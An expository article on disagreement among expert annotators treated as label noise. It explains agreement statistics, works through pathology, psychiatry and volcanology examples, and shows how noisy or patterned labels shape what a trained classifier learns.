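# Disagreement among expert annotators as label noise, and its effect on models trained on their judgements

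## How expert judgements become training labels, and how agreement is measured

Supervised machine learning trains a predictive model on many cases, such as scans or contracts, each paired with an answer called a *label*. Training adjusts the model until its own answers come close to the labels. For many questions, the answer is not recorded anywhere, so a person, called an *annotator* or *rater*, has to supply it. Developers need *expert annotators* for questions that require professional training, as in radiology or law. These experts are few and expensive, and they disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

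*Label noise* is any difference between the given labels and the true ones, whether random or systematic. When a question has one right answer, disagreement between experts is evidence of label noise because at least one of them must be wrong. But experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Researchers mostly judge the quality of expert labels by measuring agreement, so they can miss these shared errors.

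### From a scan to a test score

Suppose a CT scan shows a small nodule in a patient's lung, and the nodule is cancerous. The scan's *true label*, meaning the correct answer whether or not anyone can know it, is then "malignant". Radiologist A answers "malignant", and radiologist B answers "benign". Most training programs need a single label per scan, so the developers must reduce the two answers to one. They might use only A's answers for every scan, ask more radiologists and take a *majority vote* (the label that most annotators chose), or send the scan to *adjudication*, in which the readers discuss it or a further expert decides. If a third radiologist agrees with B, the scan enters the training set as "benign", and the model gets no information that one of the three radiologists judged the nodule malignant.

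The same thing can happen in the test set, the cases that developers hold back to score the finished model. Each test case has a *reference label*, and the model's answer counts as right when it matches that label, so the score measures correctness only as far as the reference labels are true. Suppose a similar malignant nodule is in the test set with the reference label "benign". A model would lose a point for correctly answering "malignant", while a model that had picked up the radiologists' habit would gain one for answering "benign".

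Reference labels can come from patient outcomes instead of expert judgements. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used severity grades from 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow, who had each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). They trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and tested every model in two ways. One test compared the model with the consultant whose grades it had learned, to measure how faithfully it reproduced that consultant's judgements. The other used 2,600 records from an outside database, where the reference label was whether the patient was discharged alive or died within the hour. For this second test, the researchers had to assume that grade A stands for imminent discharge and grade E for imminent death.

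### Four kinds of label noise

The label an annotator gives is a kind of measurement, and its error can have several sources. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as the true label plus an error, and divides that error into parts due to the case, the annotator and the occasion. A blurred image can mislead any annotator. An annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false each time they see it. Another annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true, then marks it false later when tired. Slips like this last one are *random error*, which varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next and shrinks when many judgements are averaged. A misleading case can produce *shared error*, which several experts make on the same case and averaging does not remove.

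Machine-learning researchers usually classify label noise by what the error rate depends on. In the simplest kind, *symmetric* noise, the rate is the same for every item. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines it as noise that leaves the true label unchanged with probability 1 − τ and divides the error rate τ equally among the other labels. For example, if a pathologist grading slides on a five-point scale hits a random wrong key on 8% of them, each of the four wrong grades is recorded for 2% of the slides.

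*Class-dependent* noise (also "class-conditional" or "asymmetric") has a rate that varies with the true label. For example, radiologists might label 20% of malignant nodules as benign but only 5% of benign nodules as malignant. A table with a row for each true label and a column for each given label describes this noise completely. When the table covers a single annotator, it is called that annotator's *confusion matrix*. Under this description, every malignant nodule has the same 20% chance of a wrong label, whether it is faint or obvious.

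*Case-dependent* noise, which most papers call "instance-dependent", drops that restriction. A large, clear nodule might get a wrong label 3% of the time and a small one behind a rib 45% of the time. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example, and adds the condition that, for every kind of case, the chance of missing a positive and the chance of a false alarm must add up to less than 1. Suppose that for some type of nodule, radiologists call 60% of the malignant ones benign and 40% of the benign ones malignant. The label is then "malignant" 40% of the time whether or not the nodule is malignant, so it carries no information. In mathematical terms, a strong shared error means that the two rates add up to more than 1, so benign nodules are labelled "malignant" more often than malignant ones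 are.

Finally, the error rate can depend on the annotator. A chest specialist might mislabel 5% of scans and a general radiologist 15%. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) combines this with the previous kind, so that the chance of an error depends on the case, its true label and the rater's expertise. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) argues that the simpler descriptions are unrealistic when different people label different parts of a dataset, because they assume a single process behind all the errors. Experimenters like symmetric and class-dependent noise because they can inject an exact amount of it into clean data. Labels from a real panel of experts probably mix all four kinds in unknown proportions.

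### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Without the true labels, a project can't count errors directly, but it can measure *inter-rater agreement*, how closely different annotators' labels for the same case match, and *self-consistency*, how closely one annotator's labels for the same case match on two occasions. The same statistics apply to both.

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's *kappa* (κ), which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

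κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

A real table shows the arithmetic. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses that two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, had made from the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each neurologist classed each patient as a certain, probable, possible or doubtful case of multiple sclerosis. Merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" gives a two-by-two table:

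| | Winnipeg: certain or probable | Winnipeg: possible or doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans: certain or probable | 87 | 4 | 91 |
| New Orleans: possible or doubtful | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Total | 121 | 28 | 149 |

The neurologists agree on 87 + 24 = 111 patients, so Pₒ = 111/149 = 0.745. The New Orleans neurologist put 61.1% of the patients in the upper group and the Winnipeg neurologist put 81.2% there. At those rates, they would agree by chance on the upper group for 0.611 × 0.812 = 0.496 of patients and on the lower group for 0.389 × 0.188 = 0.073, which gives Pₑ = 0.569. Kappa is therefore (0.745 − 0.569) / (1 − 0.569) = 0.41, which means their agreement is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On the original four grades, the neurologists agreed on 64 patients, or 43%, and kappa falls to 0.21.

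Percent agreement and kappa differ more when one class is rare. For example, two radiologists might each flag 20 of 1,000 screening scans as cancer, with only 5 scans in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 965 that neither flagged, so percent agreement is 97%. But chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0092/0.0392, or 0.23. If each radiologist had flagged half the scans, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

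Statisticians know this as one of the kappa paradoxes, which Xie (2013) traces to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In the screening example, the low kappa is a fair warning, because a developer who wants a cancer detector cares most about the flagged scans, and the radiologists hardly agree on those. In other cases kappa is harder to interpret. McHugh, in a guide to kappa for laboratory medicine, cites a comparison of visual and automated detection of abnormal samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and concludes that a laboratory director cannot tell from kappa whether there is a serious problem. A sensible remedy, which *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) takes up from Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to measure agreement on positives and negatives separately. In the screening example, the other radiologist agrees 25% of the time when one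 flags a scan and 98.5% of the time when one clears it.

### More raters, missing labels and graded scales

Cohen's kappa requires exactly two raters, and the same two must rate every item. As *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out, it gives an invalid estimate with no warning when applied to any other design, and this mistake is common.

*Fleiss's kappa* handles larger panels, provided that every case gets the same number of ratings. Each case's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If four of five radiologists answer "malignant", 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, and the case scores 0.6. Pₒ is the average score over all cases. Pₑ is calculated by pooling all the raters' labels, squaring each label's share of the total and adding the squares. Kappa is then calculated from Pₒ and Pₑ using Cohen's formula.

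Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa does not reduce to Cohen's kappa when there are two raters. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain that Fleiss generalised an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which treats the raters as interchangeable. For the two neurologists, Fleiss' kappa is 0.38 and Cohen's is 0.41, only 0.03 higher. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed the disease far more readily, and in Cohen's formula such a difference lowers the expected agreement and so raises kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a disqualifying fault, because a systematic difference between raters is a sign of unreliable labels.

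*Krippendorff's alpha* is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people answer 0 or 1 for ten items and match on six. Fourteen of their 20 answers are 0, so two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44.2% of the time. The two people differ on 40% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095. Their 60% agreement is therefore only slightly better than chance, which would give an alpha of 0.

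Alpha accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. It can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which matters for graded scales. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa also does this for two raters. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with 41 of the 200 possible ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76 when the grades were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories, because most of the disagreements were one step apart. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two raters label every case, but this is wrong, since alpha for the neurologists is 0.38, close to Scott's pi.

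For measurements on a continuous scale, such as the size of a tumour, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It estimates *reliability*, the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between cases rather than rater error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of how far a joint in the lower spine bends in six people. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43. In practice the true values are unknown, so statisticians estimate the two variances from repeated ratings of the same cases.

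There are ten forms of the ICC, and they can give different answers for the same data. They differ in whether they count a constant offset as error: if one rater always measures five degrees more than another, their "consistency" is perfect but their "absolute agreement" is not. They also differ in whether they describe a single rater or the average of several, which is normally more reliable. Koo and Li also warn that the ICC may be low only because the cases are similar. If the true variance in their example were 96 instead of 9.6, the same errors would give a reliability of 0.88. Kappa can be low for a similar reason when one class is rare.

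### The usual thresholds

Most papers still describe kappa using labels from Landis and Koch. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". McHugh worries that a laboratory could have "substantial" agreement and still produce many wrong results, and treats any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. Such labels can mislead even within one paper. Sylolypavan and colleagues describe the agreement among their 11 models as "minimal" by Cohen's kappa (average 0.255 across pairs) and "fair" by Fleiss's kappa (0.236), because they interpret the two statistics on different scales.

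Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's rule that alpha should customarily be at least 0.800, though values down to 0.667 are good enough for tentative conclusions. For the ICC, Koo and Li set the boundaries between poor, moderate, good and excellent reliability at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and they apply them to the whole 95% confidence interval rather than to the single estimate. That is good practice for any of these statistics. For example, the newspaper ratings with an alpha of 0.76 had an interval from 0.71 to 0.81, which extends above the 0.800 standard. None of these cut-offs is based on how a model will use the labels.

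### What agreement says about accuracy

Suppose that two raters answer a two-way question, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Since there is only one wrong answer, two wrong raters always match, so the raters agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time. With p = 0.9, that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If the two classes are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (2p − 1)², which for p = 0.9 is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64. The last column below shows the same calculation for a condition that 5% of cases have.

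| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement | Kappa, balanced classes | Kappa, 5% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Under these assumptions, raters who agree 82% of the time are right 90% of the time, so percent agreement is not the percentage of correct labels, although McHugh interprets it that way. Kappa is no easier to convert to accuracy, because raters who are right 90% of the time can get a "substantial" kappa or only a "fair" one, depending on how common the disease is.

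All of this assumes that experts make errors independently, which may well not be true of experts who share textbooks and training. If each rater's error rate stays at 10% and both are wrong on a share s of the cases, each is wrong alone on 0.10 − s of the cases, and agreement is 1 − 2(0.10 − s). With independent errors, s is 0.01 and agreement is 82%. If half of each rater's errors fall on the same cases, agreement rises to 90%. If all of them do, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but one label in ten is still wrong. This would happen if two radiologists had both learned that nodules with a smooth outline are harmless, and they labelled a set of scans where a tenth of the nodules were smooth and malignant.

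Even without assuming independence, agreement can still set an upper limit on accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) assume only that one annotator's being right does not make another less likely to be right. Under that assumption, two annotators are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, and they agree at least as often as they are both right. If they are equally accurate, their accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate. At 82% agreement the limit is 90.6%, just above the 90% in the example. At full agreement it is 100%, which rules out nothing, and there is no corresponding lower limit. To find out whether a unanimous panel is right, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course, and for many of the questions that people put to experts there is none.

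## Why experts disagree, and by how much

To label a case, an expert examines the evidence, judges what it means, compares it with the definition of each category and records an answer. Experts can differ at any of these steps. Developers need to know which step caused the disagreement, because a second opinion can catch a careless mistake but won't fix a badly worded guideline.

### The causes of disagreement

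*Missing information* leaves experts to guess. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave 115 US pathologists a single slide from each biopsy, although pathologists normally examine several and can order extra stains. Some of their disagreements may have come from different assumptions about the tissue they could not see.

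*Unclear guidelines* can lead experts to label a case differently even when they interpret it the same way. Seismologists who monitor volcanoes class some small earthquakes as "hybrid". Mitchinson, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Capturing expert uncertainty* (2025) that the term usually means a signal that begins like cracking rock and ends like moving fluid, but some experts also use it for any fluid-type signal with noticeable high-frequency energy.

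A *slip* is a mistake that the expert would recognise on a second look. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, one biopsy contained a tiny area of invasive cancer. Two of the three senior pathologists who set the reference labels missed it at first, and the three confirmed it only when they met.

*Ambiguous cases* lie near a boundary between categories. Breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and pathologists divide that range into four main diagnoses: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancerous cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The panel called one slide atypia. Of 27 pathologists, 13 agreed, 9 called it benign and 5 called it DCIS.

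Experts can also see the same thing and apply different thresholds. The Winnipeg neurologist, for example, diagnosed multiple sclerosis more readily than the New Orleans neurologist did. One expert's threshold can also vary with fatigue, mood or the hour of the day.

Ambiguity makes the other causes matter more. A pathologist who is stricter than a colleague, or more tired than usual, will still recognise an obvious cancer but may well diagnose a borderline case differently.

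### Bias, noise and the parts of noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separate these effects in their book *Noise* (2021). *Bias* is the average error, and *noise* is the variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Noise in this sense is narrower than label noise, which also includes bias. If each error is the judgement minus the true value, then the average of the squared errors, or *mean squared error*, splits into two parts, and noise splits further:

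mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

*Level noise* is the variation between experts' average judgements. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* gives the example of clinicians who favour surgery more than their colleagues do, whoever the patient is. *Stable pattern noise* arises when experts react differently to particular features of a case, as when one doctor consistently predicts a higher risk of death for patients with a certain second illness. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one expert's judgements of the same case. The book groups the last two as "pattern noise".

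Suppose three pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that have taken up a stain on each of four slides, and a full count gives the true percentages. Each pathologist reads every slide twice, some months apart. The table gives the average of each pair of readings. One reading in each pair was 4 points above the average and the other was 4 points below.

| Slide | True value | Pathologist A | Pathologist B | Pathologist C | Average of A, B and C |
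|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| 3 | 50 | 48 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 70 | 68 | 68 | 86 | 74 |
| Average | 45 | 43 | 49 | 55 | 49 |

The overall average is 49 and the true average is 45, so bias is 4 and bias² is 16. The pathologists' individual averages differ from 49 by −6, 0 and +6, so level noise² is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24.

Stable pattern noise measures how far each estimate is from what the pathologist's usual level would predict. Pathologist A is usually 6 points below the group, so on slide 1, where the group average is 24, the predicted estimate is 18. A's estimate was 24, which is 6 points higher. Eight of the 12 estimates are 6 points above or below the prediction and the other four match it, so stable pattern noise² is (8 × 36)/12 = 24. Each reading is 4 points from that pathologist's own average, so occasion noise² is 16. Adding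 the three parts gives noise² = 64, and adding bias² of 16 gives a mean squared error of 80.

Calculating the noise did not require the true values, so a project team can measure noise even when nobody knows the right answers. Averaging all six readings of each slide removes the noise within this group but leaves every estimate 4 points too high. Hiring only pathologist C would hide the level noise, but C's labels would be 10 points too high on average.

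*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* treats equal reductions in bias and noise as equally valuable. This is true of equal reductions in their squares, but not in bias and noise themselves. Here, cutting noise from 8 to 6 would lower the mean squared error by 28, while cutting bias from 4 to 2 would lower it by only 12.

### Errors that belong to the case

In Chew and colleagues' measurement framework, the stable annotator tendency corresponds to level noise, and within-person error corresponds to occasion noise. The part of the error that they attribute to the case does not correspond to any of the three kinds of noise.

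The difference matters when everyone makes the same kind of error on a case. Suppose a staining fault on slide 4 adds 12 points to every reading. The pathologists disagree no more than before, so noise² is still 64. Their average error rises from 4 to 7, so bias² + noise² becomes 49 + 64 = 113, but the mean squared error is 140. The remaining 27 is the variance of the shared error across slides, which a single figure for bias cannot capture.

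The two frameworks also treat stable patterns differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count them as noise. Chew and colleagues leave them out of their basic model and add them in a second version, where they stand for each annotator's own view of the right answer. Pathologist A's unusual estimate on slide 1 is plainly a mistake, because someone could count the true percentage, but whether a remark is offensive is less clear-cut.

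Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them.

The main source of error depended on how the researchers defined an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, the variance on the model's log-odds scale was 0.55 between sentence pairs, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between occasions. When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, the variance was 1.41 between annotators and almost zero between sentence pairs. But there were only four annotators, so one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the 1.41.

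### Disagreement between pathologists

Elmore and colleagues tested 115 pathologists on 240 biopsies, with each pathologist reading 60. The reference labels came from three internationally recognised breast pathologists, who first worked alone and then settled their differences in meetings. The participants matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. When the reference diagnosis was atypia, they matched it in only 48% of readings, chose a less serious diagnosis in 35%, and chose a more serious one in 17%.

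These percentages measure agreement with a panel whose members, working alone, all agreed on 180 of the 240 biopsies. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. On 17 biopsies where the panel had been divided, its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis for those 17 barely changed the results, so the disagreement isn't just a product of this panel's preferences.

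In a smaller study of difficult cases, *Atypical ductal hyperplasia* (Jain, Mehta and colleagues, 2011), nine pathologists sorted 81 breast lesions into ordinary overgrowth, atypical overgrowth and DCIS. Kappa was 0.34, and all nine agreed on only nine lesions. Even so, a clear majority of at least seven agreed on 38 lesions (47%).

### Disagreement in other fields

Psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), pairs of clinicians at 11 academic centres separately interviewed the same patients, without knowing their earlier diagnoses, and diagnosed them using the criteria proposed for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major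 depression. It was about zero for a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression.

Some of this disagreement may have come from the patients, who could have described their symptoms differently in the second interview. Many patients also met the criteria for several disorders. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in a patient whose symptoms another clinician attributed to PTSD alone. They would then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other diagnoses. This fits the results from a Houston site, where 264 patients had both interviews and kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression.

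The depression result has since circulated in a misleading form. Sylolypavan and colleagues write that psychiatrists agreed on the diagnosis "4–15% of the time", a figure that does not appear in the field-trial results. It probably comes from squaring the ends of the 0.20–0.39 range that the trial's researchers called "questionable", since 0.20² is 0.04 and 0.39² is 0.15. Actual agreement was far higher. Clinicians in Houston diagnosed depression in 36% of patients with a kappa of 0.25, which means they gave the same answer for about 65% of patients. Even among patients whom at least one clinician diagnosed with depression, both clinicians made that diagnosis in about 35% of cases.

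Sylolypavan and colleagues also cite two low kappas from other kinds of clinical labelling. Halford and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.38 between pairs of experts marking periodic discharges, a repeating pattern of abnormal brain activity, in EEG recordings from intensive care. Xia and Yetisgen-Yildiz found a kappa of 0.085 between clinical annotators who looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. If pneumonia was rare, the annotators could still have agreed on most reports, like the radiologists in the screening example.

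Outside medicine, Mitchinson and colleagues collected judgements from 89 specialists, mostly volcanologists and seismologists, on 80 small earthquakes at Ruapehu, a volcano in New Zealand. Between 10 and 13 experts rated each of eight batches of ten earthquakes, using sliders to rate their confidence that an earthquake belonged to each class. The reliability of a single expert ranged across the batches from 0.36 to 0.58 for earthquakes caused by cracking rock, but only from 0.02 to 0.17 for hybrid earthquakes.

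For one earthquake, five experts were certain that the signal was hybrid and two were certain that it was not. They probably disagreed partly because "hybrid" is loosely defined and partly because they lacked context, having seen data from only one monitoring station. Mitchinson and colleagues also suggest that the classes may be arbitrary divisions of a continuous range, like the categories of breast disease. Reliability falls when cases are similar, so the low figures may partly reflect a shortage of clear hybrids.

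### One expert, the same case twice

Disagreement between two experts includes occasion noise, because either of them might have answered differently on another day. Researchers can measure this noise only by showing the same person the same case again. Forty-nine pathologists in the breast biopsy project reread their 60 slides at least nine months after the first reading. The table shows the results alongside the project's other figures.

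| Diagnosis | Match with the panel | Agreement between two pathologists | Agreement of one pathologist's two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

For atypia, pathologists disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time and with another pathologist's reading 57% of the time. In all four rows, pathologists disagreed with themselves 70% to 82% as often as they disagreed with each other. Most of the disagreement in this project therefore looks like occasion noise, which would remain even if a developer hired a single pathologist to make the labels consistent.

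The pathologists in the study by Jain and colleagues were more consistent. Kappa was 0.56 to 0.88 between one person's repeated readings and 0.34 between different people. This means they disagreed with themselves 12% to 44% as often as chance would predict, and with one another 66% as often. Stable differences between the pathologists therefore explain at least a third of their disagreement, and most of it for the most consistent readers.

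Even a labelling project with only one annotator can check for consistency by hiding a few duplicate cases. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* describes a pilot study in which 20 clinicians estimated patients' chances of dying. The researchers repeated the third case as case 51 without telling the clinicians, whose two estimates did not always match.

### Experience, training and written criteria

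Elmore and colleagues found that experience helped only a little. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, and those who read at least 20 matched it 80% of the time, though only nine pathologists read that many. Pathologists with breast fellowship training or a reputation as breast experts matched the panel 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

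One possible reason is that practice improves judgement only when people find out whether they were right. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* lists clear and timely feedback among the conditions for developing expertise. It also cites a field study by Cox and colleagues in which experienced physicians predicted deaths in intensive care no more accurately than medical students. Pathologists probably get little such feedback on atypia, because no later event settles whether a borderline slide should have been called atypical.

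Extra evidence seems to help more. Jain and colleagues gave their nine pathologists a second set of slides, treated with a stain that distinguishes cell types, and kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Sylolypavan and colleagues quote only the lower figure. The stain also led the pathologists to class fewer lesions as atypical. But agreement could also have risen if the stain had misled all nine in the same way.

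Written criteria have a mixed record. Psychiatrists have used explicit lists of symptoms since the third edition of the DSM, and the organisers of the DSM-5 trials credit them with making diagnoses more reliable. But in those trials, clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28, even though the criteria had not changed since the fourth edition. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* notes that the working group had created separate diagnoses for mixtures of anxiety and depression, but this did not solve the problem.

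Earlier trials for the fourth edition produced higher agreement, but they used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, who often rated the same videotaped interview. With all these factors present, it is hard to say how much of the higher agreement came from the training.

A guideline can also increase agreement by discarding information. The third edition of the DSM ranked disorders, so that a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression ruled out lower-ranked ones such as generalised anxiety. This left clinicians less room to disagree about how many disorders a patient had. Later editions dropped many of these rules after a large population survey showed that they lost valuable clinical information. Developers make the same trade-off when they tell annotators to record only the most serious finding.

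### Where experts agree closely

Experts agree most on cases that are far from a boundary, such as invasive breast cancer, and on narrow questions with a defined scale. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells carrying PD-L1, a protein that doctors use to choose treatments. Across 4,441 pairs of readings on two days, the same pathologist's two estimates fell on the same side of the 1% cut-off 95.9% of the time and of the 50% cut-off 91.4% of the time. Some pathologists may have remembered the slides, so the breast project, which left at least nine months between readings, was a harder test.

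Pathologists also agree relatively well when grading prostate biopsies. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, describes a study in which 13 pathologists and two trainees graded 100 biopsies on a five-step scale. Their median kappa against a consensus of three specialists was 0.82, although this weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. In another study in the review, 73 pathologists and 12 trainees gave a lower grade than the consensus in 22.5% of readings and a higher one in only 7.0%. Because most of these errors were in the same direction, averaging the grades would not cancel them out.

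How much experts disagree also depends on which cases the researchers choose. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many examples of atypia and DCIS, although atypia makes up only 4% to 10% of ordinary breast biopsies. The ASCO Post reported that when a later analysis by Elmore and others adjusted the results to the normal mix of cases for women in their fifties, disagreement with the panel fell from about 25% to about 8%. But for slides that a pathologist had diagnosed as atypia, the panel would have chosen a less serious diagnosis 53.6% of the time and a more serious one 8.6% of the time, confirming only about 38%. Labels collected from routine biopsy reports could therefore agree with the panel about 92% of the time overall, even though the panel would reject most of the labels for atypia, the rarest and most disputed category.

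## What a model learns from inconsistent labels

A *classifier*, a model that sorts cases into categories, learns from its training labels how often experts give each label to each kind of case. It can average out the experts' random errors and become more accurate than they are, but it learns errors that follow a pattern as if they were correct.

### Noise in a two-class problem

Suppose that radiologists label benign nodules "malignant" at rate a and malignant nodules "benign" at rate b. Among nodules with a certain appearance, a share p are malignant. The malignant ones get the label "malignant" at rate 1 − b and the benign ones at rate a, so the total share of "malignant" labels is

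q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + a

A well-fitted model estimates q, but its developers want p. As p rises from 0 to 1, q rises only from a to 1 − b.

If annotators mislabel malignant and benign nodules at the same rate, and that rate is below one half, "malignant" is the more likely label exactly when malignancy is more likely than not. A model that picks the more likely label therefore makes the same decisions as it would with true labels. For example, if 60% of similar nodules are malignant and both error rates are 20%, annotators label 56% of them "malignant", which is still a majority.

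However, the model needs more data when the labels are noisy. In this example, the noise shrinks the margin above one half from 10 percentage points to 6, and the number of labels needed to detect a margin is inversely proportional to the square of its size. The developers therefore need roughly 1/(1 − 2a)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times here.

Unequal rates change the decisions themselves. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, q is above one half only when

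p > (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − b)

If radiologists wrongly flag 5% of benign nodules and miss 30% of malignant ones, the threshold is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. Nodules with a 60% chance of being malignant are labelled malignant only 44% of the time, so the model calls them benign. The table gives other combinations of error rates. Its last column uses 1/(1 − a − b)², which follows from the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove for unequal rates.

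| False alarms (a) | Misses (b) | Model answers "malignant" when p exceeds | Labels needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 6.3 times |
| 5% | 30% | 0.69 | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 5% | 0.31 | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 55% | never | 6.3 times |

In the last row, radiologists miss more than half of the malignant nodules, so even a type of nodule that is always malignant usually gets the label "benign". No amount of data will make the model answer "malignant". Real experts often err more in one direction than the other. For example, the prostate pathologists in the previous section gave too low a grade about three times as often as too high a one.

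This kind of noise doesn't change how the model ranks cases as long as a + b is below 1, because q then still rises with p. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telescope data, points out that the ideal classifiers for noisy and clean labels therefore have the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every cut-off. Only the cut-off needs to change. With rates of 5% and 30%, a nodule with p = 0.5 has q = 0.375, so the developers should flag every nodule that scores above 0.375 instead of 0.5.

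All of this assumes a model flexible enough to estimate q separately for each kind of case. A simple model must trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others, and noise can change which trade-off fits best. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) states that even mild symmetric noise can leave a linear model little better than random guessing.

### Errors that follow a pattern

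When the error rates depend on the case, the same formula applies, with different values of a and b for each kind of nodule. Suppose radiologists share the mistaken belief from the first section that smooth nodules are harmless, so they miss 80% of the malignant ones and wrongly flag 5% of the benign ones. If 70% of the large, smooth nodules are malignant, the share labelled "malignant" is 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05, or 15.5%. A model trained on these labels will classify such nodules as benign with some confidence. Ten times as many labels would only bring its estimated probability of malignancy closer to 15.5%.

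The model now ranks the nodules incorrectly, and the developers can't detect this from the labels. Lowering the cut-off won't fix the problem, because to catch the smooth nodules they would have to flag everything that scores above about 15%, including many other nodules that really are benign.

Whether an error is random or patterned depends partly on what the model can detect. If the model received only the size of each nodule, and smooth nodules came in all sizes, it could not distinguish the radiologists' mistakes from random misses. A model that receives the whole scan can learn the radiologists' rule.

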